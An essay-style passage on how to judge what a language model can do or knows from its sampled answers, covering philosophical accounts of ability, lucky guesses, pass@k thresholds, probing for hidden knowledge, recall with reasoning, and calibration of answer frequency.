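All of Mandelkern's cases concern a specific ability, such as hitting the bullseye on this throw. A general ability is an ability to do a type of thing, such as hitting bullseyes. Even Mandelkern, who defends the success principle for specific abilities, says that doing something once obviously doesn't show that a person can do it in general. A person can also have a general ability without the specific one, since a good player who is drunk at 3 pm may be unable to hit the bullseye then.

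For a language model, the specific claim is about one sample, and the general claim is about what happens whenever somebody asks. In the made-up example where Canberra has a probability of 0.60, Mandelkern's approach gives a 60 per cent chance that the model will be able to name the capital in its next sample. On Jaster's approach, the model has the ability if 0.60 is high enough for the purpose. Both approaches use this probability, and one correct sample is poor evidence of its value. People who ask what a model can do nearly always want to know about more than one sample, so even if Mandelkern is right about Susie, one success doesn't answer their question.

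In a very weak sense of "can", one success is also more than enough. Schwarz (2021), in *Ability, control, and chance*, gives the example of Cyril, who doesn't know the digits of pi. In one sense Cyril can't recite the first ten, but in another he can, because he only has to say "three", "one", "four" and so on, and he is able to say each word. Schwarz also imagines a program that takes any text and returns a random string of symbols, and asks whether it can translate *War and Peace* into English, since there is some chance that it will. Schwarz's theory implies that it can, but Schwarz is unsure whether to accept this.

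A language model that samples without truncation gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in this weak sense it can answer any question. Top-k sampling makes some of these answers impossible by excluding less likely tokens. Neither fact helps someone decide whether to rely on the model.

### Reliable success if the model "tries"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities as belonging only to agents, so a glass can be disposed to break but has no abilities. One could object to the comparison with darts players on these grounds. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that people often talk about what artifacts can do, and they offer an account of such talk that doesn't depend on whether models are agents. In their view, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried".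 They mean general capabilities, not success on a particular occasion.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the need for reliability with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks each token at random, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a language model has ever given, including all the correct ones. They conclude that hardly any claims about its abilities are true.

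Reliable success doesn't show that a model can answer either, because the model may get the right result by doing something else. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply, 57, is correct, but the model hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore count an output as an attempt at a task only if the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at that task. In their behavioural test, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as writing "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that always outputs 57 fails the first part. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second, even if it happened to output 57 the first time.

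To evaluate a capability, testers prepare many questions and several sets of background conditions. Under each set, they take one output per question and discard the outputs that fail the test of whether the model was trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

Testers keep the model and their chosen way of measuring the task fixed throughout the evaluation. Harding and Sharadin use "the model" to mean only the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. The prompt's wording, the temperature, the sampling procedure and the random seed are background conditions, which testers may vary. Capability in this sense is therefore different from robustness. If a model answers a range of questions correctly under greedy decoding but gives each correct answer a probability of only 0.60 at temperature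 1, it has the capability, though none of those answers is robust at temperature 1 with a threshold of 0.8.

Harding and Sharadin intend this result. They compare an unfavourable setting to a dim room, in which an expert on Chinese vases may fail to spot a forgery without losing the skill. They also describe a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability that matters to people who use a chatbot. Testers measure it by holding fixed everything the user can't change. In a typical web chatbot the user can change only the prompt, so the company's decoding method affects whether the model has this ability.

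Random decoding complicates the test for trying. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.60 however the question is worded. If its first reply is "Canberra", its reply to the reworded question will still differ 40 per cent of the time. The output then fails the test only because of random sampling. Drawing many samples for each wording and comparing the frequencies would avoid this mistake.

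Discarding outputs, like leaving out refusals, can also raise the measured success rate well above the rate at which users get correct answers. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming that a model has an ability when it tries to answer only a narrow range of questions.

Treating the seed as a background condition also risks mistaking lucky guesses for ability. Suppose a program answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a virtual coin. A given seed gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, so a tester who tries 1,024 seeds has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The test for trying should exclude such a program, because its answers don't depend on the questions. Running the successful seed on ten new questions would also expose the guessing.

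In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin come close to the definition of robustness. They consider a model trained so well that no prompt makes it produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it still has the ability. One solution is to require that the action be practically available to the model. They measure availability, for a given prompt and set of conditions, by adding up the probabilities of all the output texts that count as performing the action. The same sum determines whether an output property is robust.

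### How unlikely is a correct guess?

One correct answer may show little about how often a model will be right, but it could still show that the model has the relevant information. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rely on this idea. They asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings, and treated a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign of "latent" knowledge. Their argument has four steps:

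1. The model answered an open question correctly at least once.
2. A model without the knowledge would have had to guess.
3. An open question has so many plausible answers that a guess would almost certainly be wrong.
4. The correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the model has the knowledge.

Faghih and colleagues use the capital of France as an example. Even if a model had worked out that the answer must be a city, it would still have thousands of cities to choose from. They add that one correct answer doesn't show that the model is reliable.

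Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is. Let K be the hypothesis that the model has the knowledge and C the observation of a correct answer:

$$\frac{P(K \mid C)}{P(\text{not } K \mid C)} = \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(C \mid K)}{P(C \mid \text{not } K)}$$

The last fraction is the probability of a correct answer if the model has the knowledge, divided by the probability if it doesn't. If a model with the knowledge answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a model without it picks at random from 5,000 equally likely cities, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.0002, or 4,500. A correct answer would therefore change odds of 9 to 1 against the model having the knowledge to 500 to 1 in favour.

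On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time, so the fraction is only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. The same person should move from odds of 9 to 1 against to 5 to 1 against, and should still think the model is more likely to be guessing. Faghih and colleagues make their argument only for open questions, where step 3 is most plausible.

Some open questions are also easy to guess. A model that hasn't learned the capital of France would probably name the most famous French city, which is the capital. If it did so 80 per cent of the time, the fraction would be about 1.1, and the answer "Paris" would be almost no evidence that it had learned the capital. "Canberra" is much better evidence, because a model guessing the capital of Australia would be more likely to say Sydney.

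The argument also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model might have learned only that Australia's capital is one of three cities, and pick among them. A correct answer is strong evidence that the model has some information about the question, but weaker evidence that it knows the answer.

Grading mistakes also limit how strong the evidence can be. If a grader wrongly accepts 2 per cent of incorrect replies, a model that doesn't know the answer has at least a 2 per cent chance of getting a "correct" label, so the fraction can't be much above 45 however hard the question is to guess. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting a label only if at least three of four grading models agreed on it.

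With many tries, even unlikely guesses can succeed. The table shows the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right (pass@k).

| Chance that one guess is right | 1 try | 8 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.996 | Almost 1 |

With eight tries, one correct answer is still good evidence that the model can answer a question with thousands of plausible answers. With 256 tries, a model guessing at random would get about 5 per cent of such questions right at least once. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, it would nearly always guess right at least once. The number of correct answers is much more informative than whether there was at least one. A model that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time would give about 230 correct answers in 256 tries, so a single correct answer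 looks far more like a guess.

Researchers have used hundreds of tries to decide what a model can do. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) studied small models on mathematics problems and defined capability as whether a correct answer exists in the model's output distribution. Since every answer has some probability, they required the probability of a correct answer to exceed a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. They counted a problem as within the model's capability if at least one of 256 responses was correct. With 95 per cent confidence, one success in 256 shows only that the probability is above 0.0002, which is the chance of guessing correctly at random among 5,000 options.

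Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, set a much higher threshold. They treat a problem as reliably solvable only if the model succeeds with probability at least 0.125, or an average of one success in eight tries. They chose this threshold to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". But a model at exactly 0.125 has a 34 per cent chance of failing all eight tries.

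The choice of threshold affects a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new capabilities. Kim and colleagues found that this training, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones, made correct answers more frequent without extending the model's capability. Wang and colleagues argue that it can create new capabilities. In their example, a problem has five steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.3 to 0.7, so the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.0024 to 0.168. The model has gained a capability if the threshold is 0.01, but not if it is 0.001, because the model was already above that threshold before training.

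### A lucky draw and a lucky fixed guess

A model without the knowledge can be right by luck in two ways. In a lucky draw, the model spreads its probability over many answers and the sampler happens to pick the true one, as with the fifty possible years for the bridge. In a lucky fixed guess, the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer for reasons mostly unrelated to the truth, and that answer happens to be true.

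Repeated sampling shows when a correct answer was a lucky draw, because a model that named the right year with probability 0.02 will almost certainly name a different year next time. If a model always makes the same guess, though, resampling won't show that a correct answer was a guess. The table compares three invented models. One picks uniformly at random from a country's ten largest cities, one always names the largest city, and one has learned the capitals and states them correctly 98 per cent of the time. The last column covers twenty countries whose capital is among the ten largest cities but isn't the largest, such as Australia.

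| Model | "What is the capital of France?", asked 59 times | Twenty other capitals, asked once each |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from the ten largest cities | About 6 correct | About 2 correct |
| Always names the largest city | 59 correct | 0 correct |
| Has learned the capitals | About 58 correct | About 20 correct |

On the repeated question, the model that always names the largest city does slightly better than the one that has learned the capitals. Its answer, "Paris", would correctly pass a robustness test at a threshold of 0.95, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model has learned which city is the capital.

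A model can still be right by luck under greedy decoding. If it slightly prefers 1931 among its fifty candidate years, and 1931 happens to be right, it will return the right year every time. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so random sampling can't explain their correct answers. But rewording the question can shift a weak preference to another year, so each wording may give a model that doesn't know the answer another chance to be right.

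Asking different questions on the same subject can expose a model that guesses by a fixed rule, but only if the rule gives wrong answers to some of them. A model that names the largest city whenever it is asked for a country's capital would be right about both Britain and Japan. A model that always says yes gets a perfect score on yes-or-no questions if all the correct answers are yes, and 50 per cent if half of them are no.

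Harding and Sharadin describe a real case of this kind. The early language model BERT scored well on tests that asked whether one statement follows from others. Other researchers found that it relied largely on simple cues, such as treating a conclusion as valid if it shared enough words with the premises. It performed worse on examples they wrote in which those cues pointed to the wrong answer.

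Isolated facts are harder to check because there may be no rule that connects them to other questions. If a model always gives 1931 as the opening year of a particular bridge, a tester can ask it about a hundred other small bridges. If it answers most of them correctly, it is probably not guessing. If it answers only two correctly, the first answer may well have been luck, although the model could have learned that date without learning the others.

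### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Several philosophers quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* hold that a lucky guess is not knowledge, even if it is true. One proposed explanation is the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. The encyclopedia's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as its main defenders.

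The safety condition requires that a belief could not easily have been false, but it can also be applied to a language model's answers without settling whether the model has beliefs. A correct answer sampled by luck is unsafe because a slightly different random number would have produced a false one. The answer "Canberra" at a probability of 0.60 is unsafe for the same reason, even though it is the most likely answer. At 0.999 it is much safer, but "could not easily" doesn't specify a probability, so the condition doesn't by itself set a threshold for robustness.

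A lucky fixed guess is harder for the safety condition to exclude. Suppose a model answers 56 to every multiplication problem, including 7 × 8. It would always give that answer to 7 × 8, and the answer is necessarily correct, so it could not easily have been false and seems safe when considered alone. Williamson and Pritchard deal with such cases by asking whether the method that produced the belief could easily have produced a false belief about something else. The model would also answer 56 to 7 × 9, so its method isn't safe.

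This wider condition requires the same evidence as the test with twenty capitals, and it is just as hard to decide which other questions to include. Naming the largest city is a safe way to answer questions about the capitals of France, Britain and Japan, but not if someone could easily have asked about Australia, where the largest city is not the capital.

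## Facts a model has stored but does not reliably state

A model can store a fact and still state it rarely or never, so sampling can miss facts the model has learned, just as a lucky guess can make it look as if the model has learned a fact when it hasn't. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and names Canberra in only 2 per cent of its samples. That answer isn't robust at any useful threshold, but the low rate doesn't show whether the model never learned the capital or learned it and can't reliably produce it in reply to this question.

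### Sorting facts by how often the answers are right

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested which facts a model had learned before they fine-tuned it (trained it further). They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S in ten prompts, each with a different set of four example questions and answers. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories. The last column of the table shows the model's accuracy on test questions after fine-tuning on a natural mixture of other facts.

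| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not used | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not used | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | 1.8% |

Greedy decoding alone would have classed the weakly known facts as unknown. Gekhman and colleagues reasoned that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. This inference is doubtful when the answer is easy to guess. One of their weakly known examples asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does, and a model could well produce the right answer, "journalist", at least once in 160 samples just by guessing.

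The fine-tuning facts and the test facts didn't overlap, so fine-tuning could not have taught the model the test answers. With every training mixture, the model answered at most 3.2 per cent of the unknown questions correctly. The researchers took this as a strong sign that the model lacked most of those facts. But a model that had stored the facts but couldn't produce them would also have scored poorly, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent record of what a model knows.

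The choice of fine-tuning data changed how often the model stated facts it already had. It answered 69.9 per cent of the "maybe known" test questions correctly after training on "maybe known" facts, compared with 60.1 per cent after training on highly known facts. Neither training set contained the test answers, so the difference of about ten points came from better use of what the model had already learned.

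### Ranking answers instead of generating them

A model might store a fact and never generate it at all, in which case even the 160 samples would miss it. To look for such facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge by ranking. For a question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible incorrect answer b. A scoring method S gives each answer a number, and the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

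$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, which the researchers call full knowledge.

K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's token probabilities. One takes the probability of generating the answer, another adjusts that probability for length, and a third prompts the model to judge whether the answer is correct and takes the probability that it outputs "correct". An internal method can also use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes before producing next-token probabilities. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state after the model has processed a question and a candidate answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. By their definition, the model has hidden knowledge if an internal method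 ranks answers better than every external method.

Researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about who married a person, made a product, wrote a book or released a musician's records. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they took a greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model graded the answers. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the samples did not include the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

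One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW". The table shows three of the scores the researchers calculated for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
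| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight correct-incorrect pairs. The probability of generating the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of calling it correct ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. By this definition the model fully knows the fact, even though it would name BMW about three times in four. The definition requires only a perfect ranking, so it is met even though the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8 per cent chance of being correct.

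The probe had a higher average K than any external method in all 12 combinations of the three models and four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40 per cent; for example, a K of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the best external method would give a gap of that size. The average gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never generated the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. The share was 7.2 per cent under a stricter count, which required that no correct answer had appeared in any wording and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01. The Volvo question fails the stricter test because "Volvo" appeared among the samples. By the rule of three, an answer absent from 1,000 samples could still have a probability of up to about 0.3 per cent, so these answers were very rare but not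 impossible.

Hidden knowledge also limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers ensured that the reference answer was among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent. For about 8 per cent of the questions, then, the right answer would have had the highest probe score if the model had produced it.

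### Whether the probe adds information of its own

A probe is trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so it might succeed because of what it learned from those labels rather than what the model has stored. It could have memorised facts that reappear in the test, or learned which sorts of names tend to be right.

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the probe's training data. For relations such as marriage, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa, because a probe that learned whom Anna married would also have learned who married Anna's husband. The probe was linear, so it computed only a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers and had little room to store facts. Training it on 1,000 questions worked nearly as well as training it on 2,000.

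They also tried to stop the probe from merely detecting whether the model found a question easy. For training, they used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had produced at temperature 2. The test compares answers to the same question, so a signal about the question's difficulty would raise or lower all their scores together without changing their order. The researchers didn't check whether this way of choosing training examples made a difference.

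Chance is also unlikely to explain the 9 per cent. For the marriage questions, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average, and a random ranking would put a given answer first among 200 only 0.5 per cent of the time. A preference for probable text wouldn't explain the result either. The correct answers in the training data were the model's greedy answers, so a probe that had learned to favour probable text would have ranked a never-generated answer low.

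These controls don't rule out clues in the wording of the answers. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline that used ten surface features of an answer matched or beat probes on new data. In a separate test with exact labels, the probability the model gave "yes" relative to "no" separated valid from invalid items with a score of 0.887 to 0.980, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe added 0.076 to the score for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. On this evidence, much of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities, and the model fails because its threshold for saying "yes" is wrong.

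*Inside-Out* partly answers this criticism. It compared its probe with the probability that the model calls an answer correct, which is the same kind of measure as a preference for "yes" over "no", and the probe did better on every kind of fact. But the study did not compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the answers, so it is hard to say how much of the 40 per cent gap comes from stored facts.

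Another possible control is to train the probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses the hidden states of a second model, given the same question, to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. If they predict success as well as the first model's own states do, the signal may come from features of the question that any model can detect. This result would be harder to interpret for answer rankings, because the second model might have learned the same fact.

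### Facts that come out only in the right context

Calderon and colleagues did not use hidden states, so they could test commercial models. Their test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten tasks. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Two tasks measure encoding, or whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia text from just before Paterson's name. In the other, the same text is followed by a question about the bassist. Four tasks measure knowledge by asking questions without the passage. Two are wordings of a direct question, whose answer is Paterson, and two are wordings of a reverse question, whose answer is the band. The other four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

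The majority rule for passing a question also applies to the encoding tasks. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. The researchers required only one encoding task because reproducing the fact in any context suggests that the model has stored it. They required all four knowledge questions because someone who knows a fact should be able to state it however the question is worded. When measuring encoding, they did not let the model use thinking (reasoning written before the answer), so that it could not work out the fact from other facts.

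The study tested 13 models, five of which are shown in the table. Newer versions have since replaced all five. The last three columns add up to the share of encoded facts, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
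| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When answering without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of all the facts even though they had encoded them, so most of their wrong answers concerned facts they had stored. The smallest Gemma model had failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, so its wrong answers usually reflected missing information.

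Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, which require a model to pass at least one of two encoding tasks but all four knowledge questions. A model that passed every task independently with probability 0.8, with or without the passage, would meet the encoding standard 96 per cent of the time and the knowledge standard only 41 per cent of the time. The same definitions can widen the gap between rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-viewed. Among encoded facts, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. These figures fit Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the main difficulty with rare facts is recall, but a stricter test for knowledge than for encoding could produce a similar pattern.

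Comparing direct with reverse questions gives better evidence, because the same rule applies to both. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. If the model had stored the link between the two names in only one direction, reverse questions should also have been harder in multiple-choice form. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could apparently recognise answers they couldn't produce, unless the wrong options for the reverse questions were easier to rule out. Wording mattered much less than direction. The researchers compared formal and conversational versions of the questions 104 times and found no significant difference in the share a model passed.

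*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that a model's score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer, fell from 65.0 to 44.0 per cent after fine-tuning on a specialised subject. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so these scores alone don't show that the model could still recognise the answers it had stopped giving.

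The results of WikiProfile don't depend much on the majority threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up an even larger part of their errors. Eight samples per question were also enough to estimate the overall shares, though the classification of any single fact is much less certain. When the researchers repeatedly redrew eight samples from their data, the share of questions passed varied by less than one percentage point.

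### Availability and robustness

Calderon and colleagues considered three possible reasons why thinking made many of the encoded facts accessible. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often by chance. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it recall the stored fact.

A correct answer is available if at least one sample gives it, and robust in the strict sense if every sample does. Suppose a model is asked where the band Oasis played its first show. Without thinking, it gives the same wrong answer eight times. With thinking, its answers vary, and two of them correctly name the Boardwalk club in Manchester. The right answer has become available but is far from robust. More varied answers can make the right answer available, but they can't make the model give it every time, because that requires less variety.

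The researchers therefore compared the models at a range of standards, from one correct answer in eight to eight in eight. Thinking improved availability in all the models. In six models trained to think before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it also raised the share of questions answered correctly in nearly every sample, which greater variety can't explain. In three Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, thinking made correct answers more available but less robust. The difference may come from the training, though the two groups also differ in size and data.

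To test whether the models were inferring the answers, the researchers looked at facts that a model didn't know without thinking. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of these facts if the model had stored them, and less than 20 per cent if it hadn't. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. They accept that this isn't proof, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. But each question is about a single fact, so there is little to infer.

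Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it raised success by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct questions, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. However, models that were thinking failed to recall some facts they had recalled without it.

### How thinking brings out a fact

Reasoning helps models answer questions such as who wrote a certain book, which is odd because there are no steps to reason through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why. They drew 100 samples for each of 2,000 factual questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give at least one correct answer, regardless of how many samples the researchers counted. This probability nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on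 SimpleQA Verified.

The decoding settings may have contributed to the Qwen result. The researchers used top-p sampling with the developer's recommended values, p = 0.95 with reasoning on and p = 0.8 with reasoning off. The lower value removes more of the unlikely tokens, so it may have removed some correct answers when reasoning was off. A difference in settings can't explain the improvement in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the same settings in both modes.

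Part of the improvement came from writing more tokens, which gives a model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent with no reasoning to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other set of questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched that of real reasoning.

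The content of the reasoning mattered as well. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but it correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings.

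The model generates the supporting facts in its reasoning itself, so they can be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when all these facts were true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among samples for the same question.

Training can also make stored facts easier to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models did not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning could improve this reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded the rare samples in which a model gave the right answer, and the model then gave such answers reliably without reasoning first. This is clear evidence of stored facts only if the test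 questions differ from the rewarded ones, because rewarding one answer out of many reveals which one is right.

### Hidden knowledge or dependence on context

*Inside-Out* and WikiProfile both show that a model can fail to state a fact that it has in some sense stored. In *Inside-Out*, the right answer can be identified from the model's hidden states although the model almost never generates it, while in WikiProfile the model generates the right answer only in a suitable context. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right prompt would bring out.

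This is plausible because the probe uses the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and the candidate answer. The words "Volvo Buses" are therefore part of the context, and they may bring out a link to the B58 that the question alone doesn't. In that respect the probe is more like a multiple-choice test than a search for an answer that was already present when the model replied "BMW".

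To separate the two explanations, researchers could start with the questions for which the probe ranks the right answer first but 1,000 samples never contain it. They would give the model a passage that leads up to the answer, or switch on reasoning, and sample again. If the right answer became common, the model's recall depended on context. If the answer stayed absent in many suitable contexts, and the probe still did better than a classifier that saw only the candidates' text, the case that the model has knowledge it can't express would be stronger. If the text-only classifier did just as well, the probe's ranking would be no evidence that the model had stored the fact.

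A passage may help the model guess, so a smaller hint would make a cleaner test. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the right answer for the model to complete. But a model given "Canb" could write "Canberra" just because hardly any other city name begins that way. The test therefore also supplies wrong first tokens that belong to the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. If the model completes these just as readily, its success with the right token is weak evidence that it has stored the answer.

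Showing that a model has not stored a fact is harder than showing that it has, because another context might still bring the fact out. The model has probably not stored it if it fails when asked the bare question, when allowed to reason and when given the original passage, and does no better than chance on multiple choice. A thousand wrong answers to the bare question are much weaker evidence, because they all come from one way of eliciting the fact.

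## What the frequency of an answer says about truth and confidence

Drawing more samples shows how often a model gives an answer, but not whether the answer is true. A model can repeat a false answer as consistently as a true one, and its answers can vary whether or not any of them is right.

| Case | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly true | Of which European country is fado the national music? | Portugal every time |
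| Robustly false | Who are the football world champions? (asked in 2023) | France every time, although Argentina won in 2022 |
| Unstable and sometimes true | What does the cancer drug sotorasib target? | Sometimes the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes G12D |
| Unstable and false | What does the protein STARD10 do? | A different function each time, never the right one |

The questions about fado, sotorasib and STARD10 come from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The World Cup case is a thought experiment from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A model whose training ended before the 2022 final would probably name France, the 2018 winner, and drawing more samples wouldn't correct the error.

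Disagreement among samples limits how accurate a model can be. If a question has one right answer and the model's most common answer has a probability of 0.40, the model is right at most 40 per cent of the time. Agreement does not guarantee a minimum accuracy. If the most common answer has a probability of 0.99, the model is right 99 per cent of the time if that answer is correct, and at most 1 per cent of the time if it is wrong.

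### Frequency and accuracy

On average, frequent answers are more often correct. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, OpenAI researchers asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and kept each model's most common answer. They then compared how often those answers appeared with how often they were correct. A model is calibrated in this sense if the two match, so that 75 per cent of the answers that appear in 75 of 100 samples are correct.

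For every model in this 2024 test, answers the model gave more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equaled frequency, and larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

The choice of questions probably affected these results. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. This removed many questions that those models answer correctly every time, so the frequent answers that remained were probably wrong more often than in ordinary use. The researchers also grouped answers by their exact text, which understates an answer's frequency if the model words it in several ways.

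Newer results also show that frequency is informative, but how informative depends on the model and the task. When Pinhanez and colleagues tested a small Llama model, more than a quarter of its consistent answers were wrong. Welch and colleagues found that agreement among samples was a much better guide for mathematical questions than for pet photographs.

Calibration also depends on the decoding method. Suppose a model is calibrated at temperature 1. On questions where its probabilities are like those in the Canberra example, the top answer appears 60 per cent of the time and is right for 60 per cent of the questions. At temperature 0.5, the top answer appears 83 per cent of the time but is still right for only 60 per cent of the questions. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because it gives every answer a frequency of 100 per cent.

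Even a perfectly calibrated model will give some false answers consistently. If it gives 1,000 answers that each have a probability of 0.95, about 50 of them are false. Each answer, true or false, will appear in about 95 of the next 100 samples, so further sampling can't identify the false ones.

### Confabulation

People often call any false statement by a language model a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower term, confabulation, for a false answer that is also arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. If a model given the same prompt twice names sotorasib's target as G12C in one sample and G12D in the other, only the G12D answer is a confabulation. The G12C answer is true, although the model may have produced it by chance.

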